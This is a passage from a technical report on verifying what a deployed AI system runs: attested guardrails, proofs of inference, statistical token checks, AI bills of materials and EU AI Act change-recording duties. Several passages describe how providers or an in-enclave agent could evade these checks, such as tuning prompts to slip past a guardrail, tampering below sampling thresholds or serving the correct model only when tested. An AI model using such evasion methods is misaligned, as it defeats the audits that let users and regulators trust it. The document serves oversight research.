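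The researchers tested the user's checks by altering a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught all 210 changes. This suggests that the code works, but any correct use of hashes and signatures would catch such changes. A harder test would have put a hostile agent inside the enclave.

Each stage took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. For example, generating a response in the content-safety test took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing the signed document added 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two content-safety measurements, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. The models ran outside the enclave, and the extra time came from encryption and network proxies.

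The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to hold all of the guardrail's software in memory. The difference comes to about $131 a month, which most businesses could afford but a hobbyist might not want to pay.

### Why it isn't proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples (recall 0.54), and about four in ten of its warnings concerned harmless text (precision 0.59). Classifiers that a company trains for its own product can do much better, as Anthropic's have, but a valid proof doesn't indicate how accurate the guardrail is.

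Users need the guardrail's source code to calculate m, but publishing it also lets a dishonest developer practice evading the guardrail. The developer could keep rewriting the agent's private instructions until misleading financial advice got through, then attach a valid proof to each piece of advice.

An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also exploit a flaw in f to send answers that bypass the guardrail, and m would still be correct. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other material that can't execute.

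The proof-of-guardrail Telegram demonstration signs a hash of the response without the user's message, so a developer could obtain a signed "yes" to one question and present it as the answer to another. The main design prevents this by including the message in the hash.

### The opposite gap to weight lineage

Proof-of-guardrail covers the classifier, which a weight-lineage record leaves out, but it doesn't cover the model's weights. GPT-5.1 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the wrapper could establish at most that it had contacted the genuine API. If OpenAI replaced the model behind that API, m would stay the same. The system prompt is part of the private agent, so the developer could also make an edit like the ones that changed Grok in 2025 without changing m.

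In these experiments, the measurement covered the code that called the classifier and acted on its verdict, but not the classifier's weights, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service. A host could have compressed or replaced those weights, as Together AI replaced a Mistral model in January. Running the classifier inside the enclave would solve this, but a model with 8 billion weights would need a much larger protected machine.

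The system prompt would be easier to add. If f also put a salted hash of the private agent in the signed document, users could tell when the agent had changed without learning its contents.

### What a proof of inference binds

Proofs of inference provide the missing evidence about the weights. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, sets out a simple version. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights W. An auditor supplies an input x and receives an answer y, with a proof that

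y = LLM(W, x)

The proof keeps W secret. Wang proves each layer of the network separately to make the job manageable. If h(i) is the output of layer i and W(i) is that layer's weights, then

h(i) = Layer[ h(i−1), W(i) ]

Commitments to the values of h link each layer's proof to the next, much as commitments to checkpoints link the stages of a training chain.

Wang's proof doesn't cover training, but it can be combined with a lineage record if the W in the proof is the w(n) at the end of the chain. An auditor would then know where the weights came from and that they produced this answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable and commercially useful. With such a proof, auditors could tell whether a service still runs the version that outsiders evaluated. None of the nine providers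 that Abraham and Bucknall scored currently makes this possible.

### What the proof leaves open about the input

For the airline's assistant, x is the whole input, including the system prompt, the retrieved fare rules and the booking record. The proof treats every token in x the same way.

If the airline committed to x when it answered, it could open the commitment in a later dispute and show exactly what input the model received. An investigator could then see whether the model had misread the correct refund rule or received the wrong one.

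But the proof can't establish how the tokens got there. Suppose the booking system returned the wrong type of ticket, or an employee pasted in last year's rule and labelled it as a search result. The model would process the false text correctly, and the proof would be valid. To trace a passage to its source, the airline would need separate evidence, such as a proof that the passage came from a committed collection or a signed reply from the company that runs the tool, and even then the passage could be false.

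Wang allows the provider to hide x and show the auditor only a commitment to it. The auditor can't tell whether the system prompt has changed by comparing today's commitment with yesterday's, because every request has a different x. The provider would have to commit to the prompt separately and prove that each input contains it.

### What the proofs cost by late 2026

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge checks of language models were thousands of times slower than running the model. Two systems described in November reduced the slowdown to less than a hundred times.

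Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the first of them, on 2 November. The company wants customers to be able to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One data-centre chip could prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, but the provider needs to do this only once per roughly 16 million requests. Proving took roughly 72 times as much chip time as serving the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

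At that speed, 1,024 tokens take about nine seconds of the chip's time. But Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the measurement used batches of 24 windows, so a batch would take nearly four minutes.

Solberg explains that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the model's top-ranked token after a given window of text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither covers random sampling, and the proof doesn't distinguish a reply that the provider cut short from a shorter reply.

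Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random draws and the rule for when to stop. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Across its tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. This can't be compared directly with FlashProve's 72 to 94, because Solberg measured against a different serving program and different models. Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

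With this much overhead, a provider couldn't prove every answer from a popular chatbot, but an auditor could check a sample. If the auditor picked one request in a thousand after the answers had gone out, proving those answers would add roughly 4% to 9% to the provider's computing. The provider would have to commit to every answer before the auditor picked, so that it couldn't give the audited customers better service.

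FlashProve's reliability depends on its code as well as its mathematics. Its developers proved the protocol's main security properties in the proof assistant Lean, but according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The program that checks proofs matters most to a customer, because a bug in the program that produces them could cause failures or leak secrets but couldn't make a correct checker accept a false statement. Anthropic supplies a slow checker written in Lean as a reference, and the fast checker agreed with it on every test proof.

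### Proving a whole-number version of the model

Both FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas servers normally use floating point. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The effect on answer quality may be small, since the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

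A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version, which is a different file from the checkpoint at the end of the training chain, and someone has to show that it came from that checkpoint. If the model is open, anyone can easily check this by rerunning Sable's conversion program, which always gives the same result, and comparing the commitments. A closed model would need a proof or an attestation of the conversion, as it would for any other compression of its weights.

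### Checking a sample of the computation

Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion in *FlashProve-Next*. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name. The server runs its normal floating-point software while other code records intermediate results. The provider then commits to this record, and the commitment determines which pieces of the computation to check. For each of these pieces, the provider proves that the result is correct within the expected rounding error.

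If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 1/2 and k = 105, this is 2^−105. A cheating provider could keep making new commitments until it got a lucky selection, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the chance of success to about 2^−41.

However, Song's guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation is wrong or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could stay just below both limits on every answer and pass. Lowering the limits to 10% would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, or 6.6 times the proving work. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make nearly all the computation wrong. That's a reasonable defence for a customer worried about getting a cheaper product, but it's little help when a single word matters, because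 an airline could insert "not" before "refundable" in a genuine answer and probably escape detection.

The design handles hidden prompts better. Its published identifier, model_id, is a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. If xAI had used such a system in May 2025, the edited Grok prompt would have required a new identifier or made the proofs fail. The sampling limits wouldn't have mattered, because the proof checks the prompt directly. Song doesn't cover whether tool results are true, and the first version also leaves out classifiers and other models that process the conversation, though a provider could give each of them its own identifier.

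FlashProve-Next is much less developed than its title, *Verifiable Inference for Production LLM APIs*, suggests. In the main test, a proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds on a GPU, using a setting with fewer checks and a weaker guarantee. Song also says the argument that this version keeps the provider's secrets is partly unfinished.

### Statistical checks

Anyone who has the weights can check a service far more easily. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Token-DiFR, in which a verifier runs the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have picked the same tokens. This takes less time than generating the reply because the model can process all the tokens at once.

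Many servers choose each token by adding a random number g(i), multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's score s(i) for each candidate:

z(i) = s(i) + T × g(i)

The server then picks the candidate with the highest z. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same numbers. Token-DiFR measures the gap between the highest z and the z of the token the provider returned.

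In an invented example with T at 1, "refundable" has a score of 3.0 and a random number of 0.2, while "changeable" has 2.5 and 1.1. The totals are 3.2 and 3.6, so the server should return "changeable". If it returns "refundable", the gap is 0.4. Rounding differences between chips sometimes cause small gaps on honest servers, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of servers known to work properly.

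In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method could identify weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory of the conversation, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to identify. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so a 5,000-token check would cost a cent or two.

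Other methods compare the model's activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the activations, which a verifier compares with its own. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a different fingerprint and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But a provider could write a reply with another model, then run the advertised model over it to produce a valid fingerprint. This would save little or no computing, so a provider is unlikely to do it to cut costs, but might do it to control what the reply says.

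Token-DiFR might also have helped Anthropic find the compiler bug that made Claude pick the wrong tokens in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which the software ignored the model's scores 1% of the time and picked a token at random from the top few candidates. The method caught this in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the standard version missed the mildest form of the fault when the verifier also had to allow for differences between chips. Attestation would not have helped with the compiler bug, because Anthropic meant to run the faulty software.

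The main limitation is that the verifier needs the weights, the full input and usually the seed. Customers of a closed model have only their own part of the input, so only the provider, or an auditor with special access, can run the test. Customers of open models can use it now by setting the temperature to zero, which makes token selection non-random, so no seed is needed. A dishonest host could evade this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

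### What each method can establish

The table compares hashing, attestation and proofs of inference for the main components of a deployed system. The attestation column applies when the operator runs the component in a protected environment and the hardware is sound. The last column applies when the proof covers the whole reply.

| Component | Published hash or commitment | Attestation | Proof of inference |
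|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixes the file, but not whether a server uses it | Shows that the server loaded the file | Shows that these weights, or a whole-number version of them, produced the answer |
| System prompt | Fixes the wording and can keep it secret | Shows which prompt the software loaded, if the software hashes it | Shows that the prompt was in the input, if the operator committed to it separately |
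| User's message and conversation history | Fixes each turn in a log | Shows which program assembled the turns | Shows the exact text that the model received |
| Retrieved passages | Fixes the collection and can show that a passage belongs to it | Shows which search program ran | Shows which passages the model received, but not their source or accuracy |
| Tools and their results | Fixes the list of tools in advance, and results only afterwards | Shows which code called the tool, but not what a remote service did | Shows which results the model received, but not whether they were true |
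| Input and output classifiers | Fixes their rules and weights | Shows that the screening code handled this exchange, and which weights it used if they were inside the environment | Nothing, unless the operator also proves the classifier's own computation |
| Routing rule | Fixes the rule | Shows that the router ran the published rule | Shows which model answered, but not why the router chose it |
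| Sampling settings and random draw | Fixes the settings, and the seed if the operator commits to it first | Shows which sampling code and settings the server loaded | Shows that the tokens follow the settings and seed in Sable, but FlashProve doesn't check this |
| Agent software | Fixes one version of the program | Shows that the server loaded that version | Nothing beyond the text that the software gave the model |
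| Serving software | Fixes one version of the program | Shows that the server loaded that version, including any bugs | Shows that the answer is correct for the committed model, whichever software computed it |

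## The G7's minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

Hashes, attestations and proofs of inference each provide evidence about a component, but someone first has to decide which components to list. Software companies already have a format for such lists, the software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in other countries, describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients. The list gives details such as the name, version, producer and hash of each component in a program, and of the smaller components that many of them contain.

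An SBOM is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a library that reads image files. A hospital that runs 400 programs may not know which of them contain the library, because other companies wrote the programs. If the hospital has an SBOM for every program, it can search the SBOMs for the library's name.

AI systems also depend on trained models and datasets, which an ordinary SBOM wasn't designed to describe. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that CISA argued in 2023 that these belong in SBOMs because AI is software. The G7's cybersecurity agencies outlined an AI version in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published detailed guidance on the minimum elements.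 Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, hosts the official text.

### Where each component would go

The guidance lists 50 elements in seven clusters, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. The metadata cluster describes the inventory itself, including its author, date and signature. The other six cover the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators such as uptime. These elements supplement those for ordinary software.

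The table shows where an operator would enter the main parts of a deployed system.

| Component | Cluster and element | Hash requested in the G7 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models: name, version, hash value | Yes |
| Weight lineage | Models: description, training properties | No, only a description or link |
| Training data | Datasets: provenance, hash | Yes |
| Retrieval corpus | System: components, which include databases | No, unless the operator also lists it as a dataset |
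| Input and output classifiers | Security: controls, which include filters | No, unless the operator also lists them as models |
| Tools | Infrastructure: software | No |
| Remote services and web search | System: data flow | No |
| Agent software | System: components | No |
| Serving software | Infrastructure: software | No |
| System prompt | No named element | No |
| Sampling settings | No named element | No |

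The models cluster comes closest to a weight-lineage record. Its description element can include a model's lineage, such as the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned, and another element links to documents about the training stages. A developer with a complete chain of training proofs could link to it here, but a developer who wrote one sentence naming the base model would also fill in the element.

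The inventory would cover some things that a lineage record leaves out. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have the same hash under models but different entries under security controls, so a reader could see why they behave differently. The inventory may not have shown Anthropic's retraining of Fable's biology classifier in August, because "input/output filters", one of the working group's examples of an entry, would have been accurate both before and after the change.

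### What the list leaves loose

The most serious omission is the system prompt. xAI could have issued identical inventories for Grok before and after the prompt edit of 14 May 2025. Even the date of the latest system update might not have changed, because the guidance mentions updates to models and software but doesn't specify whether a new prompt counts. Adding an ordinary SBOM wouldn't reliably fix this, because CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files.

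Sampling settings don't have their own element either, and nor does reasoning effort, the setting that Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March 2026. Both could perhaps go under model properties, which include "hyper-parameters", but that word usually refers to choices about a model's design or training.

The G7 list includes hashes only for models and datasets. CISA's July update for ordinary software adds hashes of executable components, which would include the agent and serving software. Retrieved documents aren't executable, so they get a hash only if the operator treats them as a dataset. The working group's examples of how developers use datasets are pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but Friedman and Leiserson's own proposal explicitly includes datasets for retrieval, with a cryptographic identifier for each version.

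Authors can also enter "unknown" for a version number that the producer hasn't supplied, and for a model's hash if they don't have access to the file. The hash exception applies to almost any company that uses a closed model through an API, so an airline could follow the guidance fully and still have "unknown" where the hash of the weights should be. An explicit "unknown" is better than a blank, and CISA improved on it in its July guidance by asking authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding.

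The working group describes the elements as "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements or standards. Friedman and Leiserson object that a list nobody has to follow can hardly serve as a minimum. This criticism seems too strong, because CISA's minimum elements for ordinary software don't create requirements either, and companies can still write them into contracts. Friedman and Leiserson make a better argument when they call elements such as "security controls" open-ended and doubt that different organisations would fill them in consistently. One company might name a classifier, its version and the score at which it blocks an answer, while another might write only that it uses a filter.

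The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system can decide for itself. It recognised that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system, especially an agent, could do. But it decided against a separate element, noting that different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. It may return to the idea, but for now an agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve could have the same inventory as one that pays them out itself.

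### An inventory with a hash of the system prompt

Two proposals from 2026 cover more of what an agent's operator controls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that adds the system prompt, the agent's initial memory and its connected tools to the usual software list. Each entry must include a hash of the system prompt as loaded and the prompt's origin, such as the developer, the operator or a shared template.

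The hash of the weights is optional. A weight-lineage record puts the weights first, but making their hash optional makes sense for an operator, who always has the prompt and often doesn't have the weights. For closed models, Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate linking the model's name to a particular version of the API endpoint, much as a website's certificate links its address to a cryptographic key. The operator could then enter something more useful than "unknown", though everyone would still have to trust the provider to run the right model.

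With this format, the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would have produced a new hash. The July update would have produced one only if xAI's software had hashed the fully assembled instructions. Chu also specifies an ordinary, unsalted hash, which is risky for a short prompt.

Chu argues that this kind of inventory is necessary to detect attacks through tools, and cites an incident in which a compromised email server for agents secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. This overstates what an inventory can do. If the operator had a copy of the server's code, the altered version would have a different hash, but so would a harmless update. If the server belonged to another company, the hash of its tool list might not change.

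The format is still at an early stage. Chu calls it a conceptual specification and has released a machine-readable template with a program that checks whether entries fit it, but there is no agreed standard or certification body.

### AgentRiskBOM's record of permissions

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do. Its format links to existing inventories for software and model details, then adds fields for the agent's permissions, passwords and other credentials, memory, autonomy and logs. It also records which actions need a person's approval. If Anthropic had kept such an inventory for its internal tests in October 2026, the network access field would have changed when the company suspended live internet access.

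The table compares the two proposals with the G7 list.

| | G7 minimum elements | Agent Bill of Materials | AgentRiskBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash, or "unknown" | Optional hash or provider's certificate | Model name and version, with a link to another inventory |
| System prompt | No named element | Required hash and origin | Hash, and whether changes are controlled |
| Retrieval corpus | An entry among system components | No separate field | Sources, trust labels and retrieval logs |
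| Permissions | Access controls, as an example under security | Read, write or execute, for each tool | Tool permissions, credentials and approval rules |
| Memory | No named element | Optional hash of the initial state | Type, retention period and logs of what the agent saves |
| Autonomy | Considered and left out | No separate field | Level of autonomy |
| Sampling settings | No named element | No separate field | No separate field |

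Dutta and Moharir filled in their format for 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants and document-search systems. They then made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or switching off a log. Their software found all 33 and classified each one correctly.

The result shows that the format makes changes easy to review, which helps a company decide whether to release an update. But the test was easy, because the software compared two versions of a structured file and every change was in a field it was designed to compare. The software would have missed a permission that an operator widened without updating the inventory. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations, and they allow "unknown" as an entry.

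Dutta and Moharir give AgentRiskBOM 14 points out of 16 for coverage, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 and 2 for two types of AI inventory. These scores mainly reflect the choice of categories, since 13 of the 16 concern agents and the older formats scored zero on all 13. They didn't score the G7 list.

The 13 agents would leave little evidence after an incident. On a 100-point scale for logging, log retention and similar features, the coding agents averaged 34.6 and the document-search agents 21.0. Even with a full list of such an agent's permissions, investigators would often struggle to reconstruct what it had done.

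### How complete are inventories of public models?

The proposed formats are only useful if people fill them in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (July 2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much an automatic tool could fill in from public information for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. From a list of 2,942,466 models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and generated an inventory for each, using a tool from the software security organisation OWASP.

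The tool also gives each inventory a completeness score. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by the points available, adds up the results and deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Points available | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
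| Basic details of the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card, such as training data and limitations | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.02% |

The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The average makes the documentation look better than it is, because the tool can fill in many fields without the publisher's help. A model with the lowest score in every category would have 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty. This matches the lowest total in the study, so in practice the scale started at 46.6 rather than zero.

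The tool also gives credit for a field that contains only placeholder text. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful one in only 211, or 0.22%. Dataset information appeared in 39.35% of inventories and technical limitations in 16.74%.

None of the inventories had an entry for intended use, information about training or the type of autonomy. It's hard to believe that none of the 97,940 publishers had described what a model was for, so the tool probably failed to extract some of this information from the model cards.

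The study covers published models, and most of the components around them are added only when someone builds a product, so it can't show how well companies would document their prompts, permissions or classifiers. But it suggests that a valid inventory can contain very little information. Publishers of open models have fewer secrets to protect than the companies behind the leading closed ones. Friedman and Leiserson expect lineage to be missing most often for the most widely used commercial models, because their developers treat it as a trade secret.

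### Is an unverified inventory worth having?

The main objection to all these formats is that an inventory records what a vendor says is in a system and doesn't prove what ran. A digital signature doesn't solve this. CISA explains that checking whether the contents are accurate and complete is a separate task.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an AI inventory at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, they report that many entries in their first version relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. They then tried the format on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, and concluded that a list of components doesn't show how those components might combine to create a vulnerability.

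The researchers' solution was to replace descriptions with automated scan results. In a trial with a compressed version of gpt-oss-20b, the software checked each part of the model file against its hash and refused to load one in which the researchers had changed a single byte. This is much stronger evidence than a publisher's statement. But the scans cover only the model, which a weight-lineage record already describes, and leave out retrieval, agent software and the way an operator deploys the system.

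Another proposal, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), connects an inventory to a particular result by hashing four things together:

H(session) = SHA256( SBOM + output + user script + configuration )

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and its output goes into an audit log. This is useful for research on sensitive data, where an auditor may want to know which software produced a table of results. But the operator could have entered the wrong inventory, so other evidence, such as attestation, is needed to show that the listed program ran.

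Supporters of inventories mostly make the more modest claim that a list helps people respond once a fault is found. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says that an AI inventory reduces response times to vulnerabilities and security breaches, and CISA makes the same argument about software in general. Neither agency gives figures in these documents, but the reasoning is sound. For example, an inventory wouldn't have revealed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, but once Anthropic had identified it, any other company with a detailed inventory could have checked whether it used the same version of the compiler.

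Lineage is useful for the same reason. If researchers discover that someone planted a hidden behaviour in a popular open model, operators need to know which of their products use a model descended from it. An inventory that names each model's predecessor would let them find those products quickly. Most vendors also have little reason to lie about an ancestor nobody yet suspects.

This works only for listed components. The G7 elements wouldn't help an operator find every product that uses a faulty prompt template, but Chu's format might, because it records where each prompt came from. Friedman and Leiserson also warn that no inventory can fully capture the state or behaviour of a changing system at a particular moment.

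Even a false inventory can help an investigator if the vendor signed and dated it. Suppose an airline's inventory for 3 March lists an output classifier, but server logs show the classifier was off all that week. The inventory didn't protect any customers, but the airline can't later deny that it promised a classifier.

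## What European and American rules require to be recorded when a system changes

The G7's elements are voluntary, but some governments have binding rules on AI records. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company's duties after a change therefore depend partly on whether it has changed a model or a system.

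### Models, systems and their documents

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU.

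An AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. A company that puts its own model into its own product has to follow both sets of rules, which require different documents:

- The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation about its training and testing, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
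- If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
- The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. High-risk uses include hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

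The airline's refund assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main requirement for it is that customers be told they are talking to an AI.

For a high-risk system, Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the documentation to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs. The logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to identify the system prompt or classifier in use. A hiring tool's log could therefore show when the tool ranked an applicant but not which instructions it followed.

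### Which duties apply now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

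A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply to it is exempt from most of them until its provider significantly changes its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If two companies launch similar hiring tools, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, the January tool must comply from its first day. The November tool could avoid most of the rules for years if its provider makes only minor changes, or makes a major one that nobody notices. To detect a major change, an inspector would need reliable evidence of what the November tool consisted of on 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply to hiring tools.

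The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. It now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms, which include X. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, provide access to it and retain data and documents, but it can't recover an old system prompt that the company never saved.

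### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act's definition amounts to

substantial = unforeseen AND ( compliance affected OR intended purpose changed )

where "unforeseen" means that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan the change. The preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, is broader. It includes any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A company that moved its model to different serving software could therefore need a new assessment even if the weights stayed the same. Whether it must first find an actual effect on compliance depends on which wording a court gives more weight.

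*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes several difficult cases. In one, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a hiring tool weights its scores and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This could change who gets an interview without any new code or training data. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version.

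A third case involves four systems in a hospital. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor retrains it on more recent patients, as its original assessment allowed. Its scores become more accurate, but a given score no longer means quite what it did when the alarm system was set up, so the alarm system may perform worse. Neither system, judged by itself, has had a substantial modification.

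Under this definition, a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment is not substantial, so providers have a reason to write broad assessments. The Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan has to be. An inspector would learn almost nothing from "We will revise the system prompt from time to time" but could learn a lot from a plan that listed the permitted edits and the tests each must pass.

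In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they include examples of changes that do and don't qualify, and that routine updates generally stay outside the rule. Several CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series of papers containing this recommendation and would benefit from a narrow rule. However, CERRE also recognises the concern that a permissive approach to individual updates could leave the rule with little effect.

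### When a developer updates its own model

The European Commission treats everything from the start of a general-purpose model's main training run onwards as one model's lifecycle, so later training by the same developer doesn't create a new model, even after release. The developer must keep the documentation up to date, but GPT-4o would have counted as the same model before and after its sycophantic update in April 2025, despite the new weights.

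The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more detailed commitments for models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each such model that explains why its risks are acceptable. The report must include the system prompt and describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ.

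A signatory must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change or a new discovery has materially undermined the explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the update before the change reaches the market. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why. For its most capable models, the signatory also sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

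This is the closest European equivalent to a record of the deployed system, but whether a change requires an update depends on its bearing on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An edit like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa probably wouldn't require one. The AI Office's copy of a system prompt could therefore be months out of date without the developer having broken any commitment. Users wouldn't see the full report in any case.

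### Three changes tested against the European rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a new system prompt, a removed classifier and a short fine-tuning run. The hiring tool's column is correct only once the postponed duties have started, and the last column only if the model's developer has signed the Code.

| Change | High-risk hiring tool | Model with systemic risk, changed by its developer |
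|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A record if the change is relevant, and a new assessment if it is substantial | Usually no immediate update to the report |
| Removed classifier | A record, and probably a new assessment if the tool relied on the classifier to comply | An updated report before the change takes effect, if the classifier was part of the case for safety |
| Short fine-tuning run | A record, and a new assessment if the change is substantial | Updated documentation, and an updated report if the run undermines the case for safety |

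A new assessment would usually also mean a new or updated entry in the EU's public database. But the Act contains no general duty to notify users each time a provider changes a prompt, classifier or set of weights.

Whether a **new system prompt** requires a new assessment depends on its wording. An instruction to write shorter explanations probably would not. An instruction to favour applicants who are likely to stay for ten years could disadvantage older people and so affect compliance. A prompt that extended the tool from job applicants to employees seeking promotion would change its purpose. CERRE suggests that the guidelines cover "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", but neither of the last two prompts gives the model a new capability.

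Prompts can also bring a product under the high-risk rules for the first time. If a company writes a prompt that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The rules are less clear about personnel staff who use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

**Removing a classifier** is a stronger case for a new assessment if the provider relied on it to meet the requirements. For example, removing a classifier that blocks any ranking whose explanation refers to an applicant's pregnancy would probably affect compliance. If a customer removed it instead, the customer would become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties. CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to notify the original provider, which might learn of the change only from a complaint.

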